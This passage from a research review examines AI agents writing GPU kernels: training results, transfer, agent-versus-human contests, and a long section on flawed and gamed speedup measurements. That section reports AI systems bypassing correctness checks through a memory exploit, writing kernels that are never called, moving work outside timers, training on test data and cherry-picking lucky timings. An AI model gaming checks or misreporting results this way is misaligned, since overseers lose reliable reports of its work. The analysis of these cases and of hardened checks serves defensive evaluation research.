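| Baronio and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 100 tasks in KernelBench's style | PyTorch eager | 56% → 82% | 23% → 43% | 0.53 → 1.10 |
| Dai and colleagues | Seed1.6 | KernelBench, 250 tasks | torch.compile | 74% → 98.8% | 27.2% → 96.8% | 0.69 → 2.11 |
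| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, after imitation | KernelBench, 100 chains | PyTorch eager | – | 8.8% → 46.0% | – |
| Tehrani and colleagues | GPT-5 | extended KernelBench, 264 tasks | TorchInductor | 43.7% → 77.0% | 14.8% → 21.8% | 0.73 → 0.81 |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 400 synthetic programs | PyTorch eager | 55% → 95% | 26% → 71% | 1.03 → 1.53 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 95 tasks for Ascend chips | PyTorch eager on Ascend | 54% → 72% | 29% → 29% | – |

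The averages in the last column aren't comparable, even where the baseline is the same. Baronio and colleagues count a failed task as a speedup of 0, Guo and colleagues count it as 1, and Dai's and Tehrani's groups leave it out of the average. Tehrani's group also allowed only one attempt, while Baronio's took the best result from 16 chains of eight attempts each.

CUDA Agent is the strongest evidence that this kind of training works. Its starting model, ByteDance's Seed1.6, had the same tools and 200 turns in the test, so the training explains the jump from 27.2% to 96.8%. It was also the largest of these experiments. Dai and colleagues had a language model combine PyTorch operations into new problems, kept 6,000 after removing any that closely resembled KernelBench's, and used 128 GPUs just to test and time the kernels.

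In two of the other experiments, training improved correctness much more than speed. The reward that Tehrani and colleagues used to train GPT-5 helps explain their result. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a correct but extremely slow kernel scores 0.31, one that matches the compiler's speed scores 0.55, and one twice as fast as the compiler scores 0.77. Doubling the speed of a kernel that already matches the compiler therefore adds only 0.22. Tehrani's group acknowledge that they hadn't tuned the reward strongly for speed. Their full agent beat the compiler on 72.9% of tasks, with a mean speedup of 2.12, but it combines the trained model with a search through many candidates.

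Guo and colleagues put far more weight on speed. They handled correctness separately, then weighted each correct kernel by its speedup raised to the tenth power. A kernel 10% faster than another correct one gets 2.6 times the weight, and one twice as fast gets 1,024 times. To test how much of their result came from search, they gave the untrained model the same search procedure, which tries the model's kernels on different fragments of a program and keeps the fastest version. Search alone raised the untrained model's correctness to 81% on programs with 20 operations, but its average speedup across the whole test was only 1.03, compared with 1.53 after training. The reinforcement learning used 100,000 synthetic programs and took about 10 days on eight H100 GPUs.

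The Ascend result is less encouraging. Zhou and colleagues also gave the untrained Qwen model their set of tools, which includes detailed error reports and a searchable library of notes on the chip. On KernelBench's single operations, the tools alone raised its score from 49 to 71 correct out of 100, and the fully trained model got 73. On the 95 tasks written for Ascend, the trained model wrote 68 correct kernels and the untrained model with the tools wrote 51, but each beat the baseline's speed on 28 tasks. These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the tools seem to account for most of the trained model's improvement, including all of its improvement in speed.

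### Specialized models against general ones

Most of these groups report that their model beats larger general models. Kevin's average speedup was 1.10, against 0.78 for OpenAI's o4-mini. CUDA Agent beat torch.compile on 90% of KernelBench's complete networks, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 50% with the same tools. Mahmud and colleagues report a higher speedup than either specialized model, but their comparison is not like for like, because three of the scores they cite for other models, including Kevin's, are identical to figures in the *Kevin* paper, which used a different set of tasks. One of the three appears there under a different model's name.

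A specially trained model's advantage over a general model can shrink a lot when both get the same help. Guo and colleagues say in their abstract that DRTriton beats PyTorch on 92% of KernelBench's chains, against 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only DRTriton used the search procedure in that comparison. With the search, Claude reached 68%. It also beat eager PyTorch more often than DRTriton did on single operations (41% against 17%) and complete networks (64% against 54%). DRTriton kept a small lead on complete networks when the baseline was torch.compile. Its results are still impressive for a model with 7 billion parameters, but its clear lead is on the chains, the tasks most like its training programs.

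Dr. Kernel's results follow a similar pattern. On the chains, the 14-billion-parameter version came close to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On complete networks, 1.2% of its kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 12% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These comparisons also go out of date quickly, because their general models are from 2025. The Ascend study gives a small example of what newer models can do. Qwen3.8-27B, a later and smaller general model, beat the baseline on 37 of the 95 Ascend tasks with the tools but no kernel training from Zhou's group. The older model with that training beat the baseline on 28, though it wrote more correct kernels (68 against 57).

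If specialized training produces the best kernels, a high kernel score is weak evidence of a model's other abilities, and so of wider automation. Scores would be more informative if general models caught up without that training, but AI companies may well include kernel tasks in the training of their general models, and outsiders usually can't tell.

### Whether the skill carries over

Some evidence suggests that the learning is fairly narrow and transfers only partly to unfamiliar kernel tasks. Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 on different sets of tasks and tested each version on the same 166 KernelBench problems. Without this training, GPT-5 solved 36.1% of them. Training on 100 varied tasks from public code raised this to 41.0%, and training on 1,000 raised it to 58.4%. Training on 100 other KernelBench problems raised it to 56.6%, nearly as much as training on the 1,000 varied tasks.

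DRTriton trained its model on programs with up to five operations. Without the search, the model wrote correct kernels for 15% of new five-operation programs and none of those with 20 operations. The search helps with long programs by splitting them into pieces the model can handle.

The most direct test of transfer to a new chip is discouraging. On NVIDIA hardware, 49% of the larger Dr. Kernel model's kernels for the chains beat eager PyTorch. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same model on Ascend chips, it solved 15 of 100 single operations and 1 of 100 chains. Their larger, newer Qwen model, without kernel training, solved 20 and 1. Ascend chips organize computation and memory very differently from GPUs, and Zhou's group also set a stricter limit on numerical error. They didn't test the Dr. Kernel model before its kernel training, so it's unclear whether that training helped a little or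 not at all.

Transfer may be easier between chips with more similar designs. Zhou and colleagues mention another system, Kernel-Smith, whose makers found transfer between NVIDIA's GPUs and those of MetaX, a Chinese manufacturer. But similar programming languages aren't enough. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AMDKernelVault* that automatically translating CUDA into AMD's HIP can keep block sizes and thread groupings that suit NVIDIA's chips, and the resulting code may run slowly on AMD's chips or fail to compile. They built a collection of about 100,000 kernels tested on AMD hardware and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it. The model wrote a correct HIP kernel on the first try for 34% of tasks, the best of the models they compared, though it didn't lead on every measure of speed.

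Developers can also skip the retraining. *KLineage* (2026) describes a system that uses a general model, Claude Opus 4.6, and builds a separate library of optimization skills for each chip, including Ascend. The system takes those skills from expert kernels, so it still depends on experts having written good ones.

Similar training can improve models at more than one optimization task. Mahmud and colleagues used almost the same method to train one model to turn C programs into CUDA and another to turn PyTorch programs into CUDA, and both improved. But they trained the two separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice at one task helps with the other. None of these studies tested a kernel-trained model on other kinds of optimization, such as speeding up database queries or cutting the communication between chips in a large training run.

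None of them tested research tasks either. *MetaKernelBench* (2026), a benchmark for the transfer of kernel knowledge, lists other tests that use unfamiliar input sizes or involve translating kernels from one manufacturer's chips to another's, but those are still kernel tasks. Baronio and colleagues suggest that their method could suit other work with verifiable rewards and feedback over several rounds. Even if they are right, the method would extend only to tasks that already have a good way to check results, and choosing a research question doesn't have one.

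A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask a model to design the same experiments and explain the same surprising results before and after kernel training, then have experts judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Liu, Xu and colleagues have published Dr. Kernel's weights and training code, so other groups could try this now, though a model that small might do badly at research both before and after training.

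## Errors and cheating in measured speedups

The case for automating performance engineering early depends on a program being able to tell good kernels from bad ones without human help. Several of the largest speedups reported in 2025 were measured by programs that failed to do this. Some of the errors were made by the people who built the tests. Others were reward hacking, which means scoring well on an automatic check without doing the intended work.

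The best-known case came from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In *The AI CUDA Engineer* (February 2025), Lange, Prasad and colleagues presented a system that uses language models to turn PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then speed them up. They reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks, and released more than 17,000 kernels as "verified".

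In *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Halfacree (2025) reports that the company claimed to speed up common PyTorch operations by 10 to 100 times. Within days, outsiders had failed to reproduce these speedups. Sakana apologized and said its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report quotes Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, as expecting a gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

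Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post about repairs to the benchmark, describes a trick of this kind. The checker runs the reference program, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel then receives the same block of memory for its output and writes nothing there. When the checker reads the block, it compares the reference's answer with itself, so the kernel passes and appears very fast because it does no work.

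### Why passing the tests isn't proof

Ideally, a checker would prove that the kernel and the reference agree on every possible input. This is hard, partly because a fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Checkers therefore test random inputs and accept small differences between the outputs. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice among benchmarks and kernel-writing agents.

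A few tests reliably catch only frequent errors. A kernel that is wrong on 10% of random inputs passes five tests 59% of the time (0.9^5). A thousand tests would almost certainly catch it, but they would still miss errors on inputs that the generator never produces, such as infinities or arrays of another size.

Random inputs can also hide imprecise arithmetic. In the usual 16-bit floating-point format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a kernel that adds 10,000 ones in that format, one at a time, gets 2,048. Random numbers centred on zero mostly cancel, so the running total stays small and the flaw is much harder to notice.

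The checker's error tolerance can also let wrong kernels pass. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. KernelBench's original softmax task used lists of 16,384 numbers, so the average share was 0.00006, and with random inputs even the largest was typically a few thousandths. If the checker allows an error of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, took 2,638 kernels that had passed one public system's own tests and checked them against twelve stricter requirements, such as giving the same result on every run and working on arrays of other sizes. At least one requirement was broken by 62.1% of the kernels, and 39.5% were wrong at any tolerance. Some users may not need every requirement, and another system's kernels might do better. Still, this system's tests probably passed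 more than the 1% of bad kernels assumed in the earlier calculation. At that rate, 39.5% of the accepted kernels would be wrong only if about 1.5% of the system's attempts were sound, which seems unlikely for a recent system.

Comparing outputs also can't show which code produced them. *Dr. Kernel*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, gives an example in which a model wrote a Triton kernel for a normalization step but never called it. The code also skipped the real computation whenever PyTorch was in training mode, its default, which inflated the measured speedup. An earlier model, AutoTriton, received no reward during training for code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. A model can satisfy that rule by writing a kernel and never calling it. Liu and colleagues found some kind of cheating in about 10% of AutoTriton's output on single operations.

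### Timers that miss part of the work

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) took far more care over timing than most groups. They trained a model on KernelBench and gave each candidate kernel a GPU to itself for 30 minutes, alternating it with the reference in random order. They tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs and retested any speedup above 3x on a second GPU. During training, they caught the model shrinking the problem and returning saved results, and added instructions against both. They reported an average speedup of 17.7x and a maximum of 449x.

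*CUDA-L1* reported an average speedup that was mostly false. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and a timer attached to one stream can stop while a kernel on another is still running. Repeating the measurement for half an hour makes the result more precise but doesn't correct this error. An outside tester listed this fault, among others, on the paper's Hugging Face page. After correcting the timing and removing speed settings that ordinary PyTorch also offers, the tester found speedups below 1.5x on all five problems tried.

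After correcting the synchronization, the team reported a lower average speedup of 3.12. The median fell much less, from 1.81 to 1.42, so a minority of kernels with very large false speedups had accounted for most of the original average.

An agent can also deliberately move work out of the timed section. In April 2026, Anthropic described an example in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model had to make language-model training faster. It found a function that ran outside the timed call and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed call only looked up the answer. Anthropic caught this by checking the transcripts and excluded runs with such problems from the scores.

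KernelBench also had a timing problem that didn't involve cheating. On an H100, dozens of its tasks finished in microseconds, so launch overhead could take longer than the work. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 13 microseconds. If 10 of those were launch overhead, a kernel that did the remaining work twice as fast would take 11.5 microseconds, a measured speedup of only 1.13, while a trick that removed the overhead would score 4.3 without doing the work any faster. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the task until it took 6.97 milliseconds, which makes 10 microseconds of overhead negligible. It aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds on all the single operations and chains.

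### Slow baselines and empty tasks

Even when a kernel is correct and accurately timed, its speedup can mean little if the benchmark task is flawed. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana's team ran a newer version of its system on KernelBench's 200 single operations and chains. The average speedup was 3.13 on all 200 tasks, but 1.49 after the team excluded the 19 single operations and 69 chains it considered flawed.

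Many of the excluded tasks had inefficient reference code. One was the diagonal-matrix multiplication described earlier, on which the system's kernel ran 51 times as fast as the reference. The kernel skipped the zeros, which is a real optimization, but any engineer who cared about speed would have done the same in the PyTorch code.

Other tasks had answers that barely depended on the input. One chain of operations applies softmax to lists that contain a single number. Softmax outputs must add up to one, so the result is always exactly 1, and the chain's final output is a constant. The system's kernel hard-coded that constant and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The fault lies in the task rather than the kernel, which gives the right answer for every ordinary input and would pass even a proof of equivalence.

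The 1.49 figure may be slightly too low, because the team let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, decide which references were inefficient. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, filtered 43 tasks out of the benchmark. The Stanford lab was more lenient when it later revised the benchmark, keeping odd or redundant operations that occur in real code and repairing most of the others.

| System | Speedup first reported | Later figure | Reason for the change |
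|---|---|---|---|
| AI CUDA Engineer | 10 to 100 for common operations | 1.1 to 2 (preliminary estimate) | the system had evaded the correctness check |
| Sakana's follow-up system | 3.13 on average | 1.49 on average | the team excluded flawed tasks |
| CUDA-L1 | 17.7 on average, median 1.81 | 3.12 on average, median 1.42 | the team corrected its timing |

### The best of many timings

The Mythos Preview system card contains another example, from ordinary work at Anthropic. A user asked the model to speed up some code. After it finished optimizing, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. In its reasoning it wrote, "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low." It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded one run of 7.473 as "NEW BEST".

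Suppose the timings follow a bell curve around 7.58 microseconds with a standard deviation of 0.05, which roughly fits those figures. A single run has a 2.3% chance of coming out at least two standard deviations low, at 7.48 or less. The chance that at least one of 160 runs does so is

1 − 0.977^160 ≈ 98%

On average, the fastest of 160 runs takes about 7.45 microseconds, which looks like a speedup of 1.018 from code that hasn't changed.

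Suppose a change really makes the code 1% faster, lowering its median to 7.505 microseconds. The best of 160 runs will be about 7.37 microseconds. Comparing that run with the old median gives an apparent gain of 2.8%, nearly three times the real one. An agent that tries 160 nearly identical kernels and keeps the fastest unintentionally inflates its speedup by the same amount.

This error is easy to avoid. Timing both versions 160 times and comparing the medians would measure the 1% gain with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, and the runs would take milliseconds. The error is too small to matter for a twofold speedup, but it matters for code already close to the roofline, where only gains of a few percent remain.

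### Hardening the checks

People can arguably correct all of these faults. Liu, Xu and colleagues run each candidate in both of PyTorch's modes, record which Triton kernels launch, and reject code that launches none. The Stanford lab added random inputs from a wider range of distributions. Lange, Sun and colleagues built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, that varies the inputs and starting parameters. It also lets them time kernels on array sizes that the search hadn't used. On those sizes, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while a kernel for a larger network block kept its speedup.

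The roofline offers a check that doesn't depend on test inputs. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The task needs 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so a kernel that does all the work can't finish in under 0.138 milliseconds. A faster time proves that something is wrong. But the check misses a kernel that skips a third of the work if it still takes longer than that limit.

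Hidden tests make it harder to tailor a kernel to the checker. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which covers GPU kernels, measures the problem by withholding some evaluation tasks from the agent. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop that automates part of the repair by looking for exploits and then fixing the checks.

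Language models can help screen kernels, but they aren't reliable enough to be the final check. Lange, Sun and colleagues tuned three models to spot bad kernels from the code alone, on sets of 30 kernels with equal numbers of good and bad ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The models were right 82% of the time about compilation, 80% about memory access and 73% about numerical accuracy.

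The remaining option is for people to audit the results, as happens at kernelbench.com, an independent benchmark separate from Stanford's. According to its operator's funding request on Manifund, the site scores kernels against the roofline, publishes every agent's full transcript and lists a result only after it passes an audit for reward hacking. These audits have disqualified several impressive-looking results. The operator is requesting $15,000 over six months, a third of it to pay for their own time, which they spend mostly on audits.

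Together these measures restore a good deal of confidence, and large speedups can remain after they are applied. The same site lists a kernel by Claude Fable 5 that runs 18.7 times as fast as its reference, and on robust-kbench Sakana's system still reached speedups of up to 2.5 over eager PyTorch. The most careful groups still have people read the top-scoring attempts, although in the theoretical argument nobody would have to judge them. The Stanford lab recommends this human review even with every automatic check in place, because new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the old ones.

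Models that cheat less would reduce the burden. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, though the finding isn't specific to kernels. A large search can undo some of that improvement. If a model cheats on one attempt in 1,000, a search with 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of including at least one cheat.

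### The same faults in slower research

These faults also occur in tasks other than kernel writing. Mythos Preview found the test data for a forecasting task and trained its forecasting model on them, in the same set of tests in which it moved work out of the timed call. Zhong and colleagues examined 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks for agents that work in the command line, and found that current models could cheat on 16% of them.

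Outsiders can find errors in kernel work with unusually little compute. Sakana had published its kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run them, and outsiders refuted the claims within days. Errors are harder to detect in the earlier example of a training-data filter that adds 0.2 points to a test score. A researcher who made five runs and reported the best one would gain about 0.35 points from luck alone, more than the filter contributes. Detecting that would require repeating the comparison properly, which would take 110,000 GPU-hours.

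False results are also harder to notice in other research. A 100-fold speedup looks suspicious, and the roofline can show that it is impossible. Data filters and model designs have no such limit, and a false gain of half a point looks like ordinary progress. If AI agents take over that research and pursue its scores as hard as they do kernel timings, false results will probably be at least as common, and many more of them will go unnoticed.

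## Contests between AI agents and human experts

The same program can score kernels written by people and by models, which makes performance engineering convenient for comparing the two. The result depends heavily on how much time and money each side gets, and on whether the people are specialists.

### RE-Bench and the effect of the clock

METR, the evaluation group, published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with people at machine-learning engineering. Both sides started from the same code and had the same hardware, and a program scored what they produced. The benchmark has seven tasks:

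- Optimize a Kernel: write faster GPU code for a running-total calculation.
- Optimize LLM Foundry: make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster, with the same result.
- Fix Embedding: repair a language model whose input layer is scrambled.
- Scaling Law Experiment: use small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one.
- Restricted Architecture MLM: design a language model that uses no division or exponentials.
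- Finetune GPT-2 for QA: train a small model to answer questions well.
- Scaffolding for Rust CodeContests: write a program that gets an existing model to solve coding problems.

Only the kernel task and the LLM Foundry task are performance engineering.

METR gave the AI agents and human experts equal time instead of equal money. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Neev Parikh of METR explains that this was easier to arrange because an hour of a person's work cost so much more than an hour of an agent's. The designers also wanted tasks where people could score something early and still have room to improve after eight hours.

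The seven tasks produce results in different units, so METR rescaled them:

score = (result − starting code's result) ÷ (reference solution's result − starting code's result)

Scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and METR's own solution gets 1. The two speed tasks use the logarithm of the running time. If the starting code took 8 milliseconds and METR's solution took 1, a 2-millisecond kernel would score log(8 ÷ 2) ÷ log(8 ÷ 1), or 0.67.

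METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. The best agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. They could split their time into shorter attempts, such as sixteen of half an hour each, and only the best attempt counted. When agents and experts each had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents.

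Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, explains that people get little done in the first two hours because they need time to understand the task, but then they keep improving. He says the agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops. The agents' lead at two hours therefore partly reflects how fast they read, an advantage that would matter less against an engineer who already knew the code.

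RE-Bench also lets us compare performance engineering with other work under the same rules. On the kernel task, one agent wrote a faster Triton kernel than any of the experts did. The agents had more trouble designing a language model without division or exponentials. The standard Transformer uses both and works poorly without them, yet in most of its half-hour runs Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only lightly modified Transformers.

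The kernel task and the design task both have automatic scores, so automatic scoring alone didn't make the design task easy. The design task called for an approach far from the usual one, whereas a kernel can get faster through many small changes. This comparison covers only two tasks and uses models from 2024. It probably understates how much kernel work differs from real research, since even the design task had a fixed goal and gave results within hours.

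One agent also cheated on the LLM Foundry task. Parikh describes how it skipped the training, altered the reference model and copied it over, which met the task's criteria with a training time of zero.

Later RE-Bench results are mixed. METR ran OpenAI's o3 on five of the tasks in 2025, and it did worse than other models, though a commenter in the forum discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* advises against reading much into so small a sample. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models, especially on LLM Foundry, a speed task, and the Scaling Law Experiment, which is about predicting the outcome of an experiment. The improvement therefore wasn't confined to performance engineering. The total score for Gemini 3 Pro, which is now a year old, was still well below the level at which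 Google would suspect that a model could greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

### What a kernel costs

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025) studied kernels on their own. It used KernelBench after removing 45 of its 250 tasks, by METR's count. Most of the removed tasks had outputs too close to zero to check or outputs that hardly depended on the input. METR added 14 harder tasks from recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. It also discarded 17 kernels that used several streams, because its timer might have missed part of their work. That precaution would have prevented the error that inflated CUDA-L1's speedups.

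METR's agent ran eight attempts at once. When one finished, the agent picked one of the kernels it had so far, taking speed into account, and began another attempt from it. Most models got 300 attempts per task. If no attempt beat the original code, METR counted the speedup as 1.

On this measure, the best kernels from the original KernelBench study had an average speedup of 1.05. With METR's agent, the best kernels from three of the older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) averaged 1.81. The newer o3-mini reached 1.81 by itself, and the best kernels from all the models averaged 2.01. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the models better. The original study spent less than $1 per task, while METR spent up to $35 per task and about four weeks of engineering time on the whole project. A contest that gives a model one cheap attempt can badly understate what it can do.

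Whether $35 is a good price depends on how long the program will run:

break-even time = cost of optimizing ÷ (hourly price of the chip × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup))

METR calculated that o3-mini's optimizations break even after an average of 27 hours on an H100. As a rough check, a speedup of 1.81 saves 45% of every hour, so if an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, a $30 optimization pays for itself after 27 hours.

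METR estimates that an engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel. At $3,000, a kernel with the same speedup would take about 2,700 hours to break even, or nearly four months on one chip. Even a kernel that cut the running time to zero would take 1,200 hours. So in early 2025 agents could already do useful work on projects too small to justify hiring an engineer.

METR's study compared its agents' kernels with plain PyTorch code, a much weaker baseline than expert-optimized code. It didn't time engineers on the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether they would have written faster kernels than the agents. METR clearly thought the best experts would have. Its agents never wrote anything as novel or sophisticated as FlashAttention-2, and couldn't adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints when asked. METR also estimated that leading companies spend about five engineer-years optimizing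 inference for each model design, roughly 100,000 times the resources its agents used.

### A week on attention kernels

Thirteen months later, an agent did beat specialists' code. NVIDIA's AVO agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, spent seven days optimizing attention kernels for the B200, a Blackwell chip, with no human help. The code it had to beat was FlashAttention-4 and the attention kernel in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, each of which had taken experts months of work. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions.

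For causal attention, in which each token looks only at earlier ones, *AVO* reports throughput 0.4 to 3.5% higher than cuDNN's and 5.0 to 10.5% higher than FlashAttention-4's. For non-causal attention, the agent beat cuDNN by 1.8 to 2.4% on long texts, and the difference on short ones was within measurement noise. These margins are small, but FlashAttention-4 already ran at 71% of the chip's peak rate, which left room for a gain of about 40% at most.

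The largest gain, an 8.1% increase in throughput on non-causal attention, came from removing a check. Whenever FlashAttention's running maximum changes, the kernel has to rescale its partial result. The agent's version 19 checked whether rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not, but threads had to wait for one another at every check. Version 20 always rescales, multiplying by 1 when the maximum hasn't changed. The extra multiplications take almost no time, and removing the check also allowed a faster way of keeping memory operations in order.

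A week of tuning on eight test settings could easily produce a kernel that is fast only on those, so NVIDIA's team ran the agent's kernel on 80 combinations of text length, batch size and masking, most of which the search had never used. It beat cuDNN on 68 of them, by an average of 10%, and FlashAttention-4 on 74, by an average of 3%. The agent then adapted the kernel to grouped-query attention, a common variant that uses less memory, in about 30 minutes, and the adapted kernel was also faster than both.

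The agent had FlashAttention-4's source code in its reference library, so it began with the experts' best published ideas, and its week of work was not equivalent to the months people take. *AVO* tests how much the library matters using 24-hour searches on two other kernels. Without the library, the resulting kernels ran in 18.8 and 374 microseconds, compared with 18.4 and 327 with it. The agent could evidently manage without the library on those kernels, though Opus 4.6 may have learned many of the same techniques in training.

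A supervising process that watches for stalls and suggests new directions mattered more. Without it, the faster of those two kernels took 34.6 microseconds. The stalls were much like the loops on RE-Bench. For example, the agent would fix one compilation error only to cause another, or alternate between a fast but incorrect kernel and a slow but correct one. In 2024, people's main advantage was making better use of long time budgets. By 2026, at least for kernels, this fairly simple addition let an agent keep making progress for days.

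### Anthropic's hiring test

More than 1,000 applicants have taken Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers since early 2024, a much larger human sample than METR's. Tristan Hume, a lead on the company's performance team, designed the test. Applicants speed up a program for a fictional chip that Hume simulated in software, and their score is the number of clock cycles the program takes. They originally had four hours and were free to use AI. In January 2026, Hume described in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how successive Claude models overtook the applicants.

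By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them at the four-hour limit. Hume responded with a version that began where Opus 4 had started to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. Within months, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best two-hour result by a person, who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

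Hume gave Opus 4.5 some help in that session. The model stopped partway on the grounds that memory bandwidth made further progress impossible, which most people also conclude. Hume then told it how few cycles were achievable, and after more reasoning it found the trick. The hint was valuable because engineers doing real work often don't know how much faster a program could be. But Anthropic then tested the model more rigorously in a harness (software that lets a model spend more computation on a problem), and it beat the two-hour human results.

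| Model | Conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ordinary session, about equal to the best person in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than two hours in the harness | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

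Another 9.5 hours in the harness reduced Opus 4.5's count by 6%, and the improved harness reduced it by a further 8%. The fastest human solution, which had no time limit, was still substantially better than any of these results, though Hume doesn't say how long it took. As on RE-Bench, the models led when time was short, but people overtook them when given longer. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which may have beaten the human record.

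Hume then looked for a problem that Opus 4.5 couldn't solve. The first candidate, based on a difficult kernel at Anthropic, required rearranging data without causing memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 solved it when allowed to think for longer, probably because engineers on many platforms have faced the same problem and the training data covers it well. Hume next tried puzzles with a tiny, odd instruction set, modelled on a series of programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the first one Hume tried, and colleagues new to the puzzles could still beat the model. These puzzles became the new test, although Hume regrets that they resemble the job much less.

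For forecasting automation, it matters more that the realistic test stopped working than that the strange one still works. Opus 4.5 did very well on the fictional chip even though no real program had ever run on it. The chip's main features, such as carrying out several instructions per cycle, exist on real hardware, so known techniques applied. For a model, a new chip may be a smaller obstacle than a problem for which the usual techniques don't work, as with the Transformers on RE-Bench. Poor documentation is a separate handicap, and it slowed the 2025 system that lost to people on AMD's MI300.

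### Tests that still leave room

Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (September 2026) compares agents with engineers on 100 tasks. For each task, an engineer first wrote a Triton kernel, and its speedup over PyTorch's eager mode or torch.compile, whichever is faster, became the target. The median target is 1.78x overall, 4.14x for single operations and 1.40x for complete models, which the compiler already handles well. Agents have an hour and one NVIDIA L40S. Each system tried every task three times.

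| System | Runs that met the target | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least twice | Average minutes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.0% | 88 | 68 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.0% | 46 | 22 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.7% | 37 | 20 | 29 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15.3% | 30 | 14 | 38 |

The systems used different agent software, so the gaps between them don't come only from the models. GPT-5.6 Sol used a quarter of its hour on average, and might have done better if its software had made it keep working.

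Many of the failures had little to do with speed. Of the 1,200 runs, 565 broke a rule or gave wrong answers, and 170 of those met the target speedup. On one attention task, eleven of twelve runs beat the target of 1.63, but only one of them, at 1.70, was valid. Most of the others used less precise arithmetic than the task allowed. One run replaced attention with an approximate formula and reported a speedup of 27.86, which is more than the chip could reach if it did the full calculation. Some users would accept lower precision, so these failures came as much from ignoring instructions as from lacking skill.

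Turing doesn't report how long the engineers took. A 67% success rate within an hour is remarkable if they spent days on each kernel, but only good if they spent an hour. Turing also produces training data for AI developers, so it has some interest in finding weaknesses that such data could fix.

KernelBench Hard, a suite on the independent site kernelbench.com, scores kernels against the roofline, the hardware's theoretical performance limit, instead of an engineer's result. Agents attempt its six problems on three NVIDIA chips. In a funding request on Manifund, the maintainer describes recording how many tokens each result used, since a fast kernel is less impressive if it took eight times as much output to find.

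In the same site's Mega track, agents have to write one kernel that does all the work of producing the next token. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Claude Fable 5 was the first to do this with a single launch per token, while the other high-scoring entries needed 4 to 14. It achieved a speedup of 18.7, compared with 14.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, 11.1 for GLM-5.2 and 4.3 for GPT-5.5. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers such benchmarks a meaningful signal of how well AI systems can build themselves. But both tracks compare agents only with one another, and the baseline for the speedups is optimized PyTorch code, not an expert's kernel.

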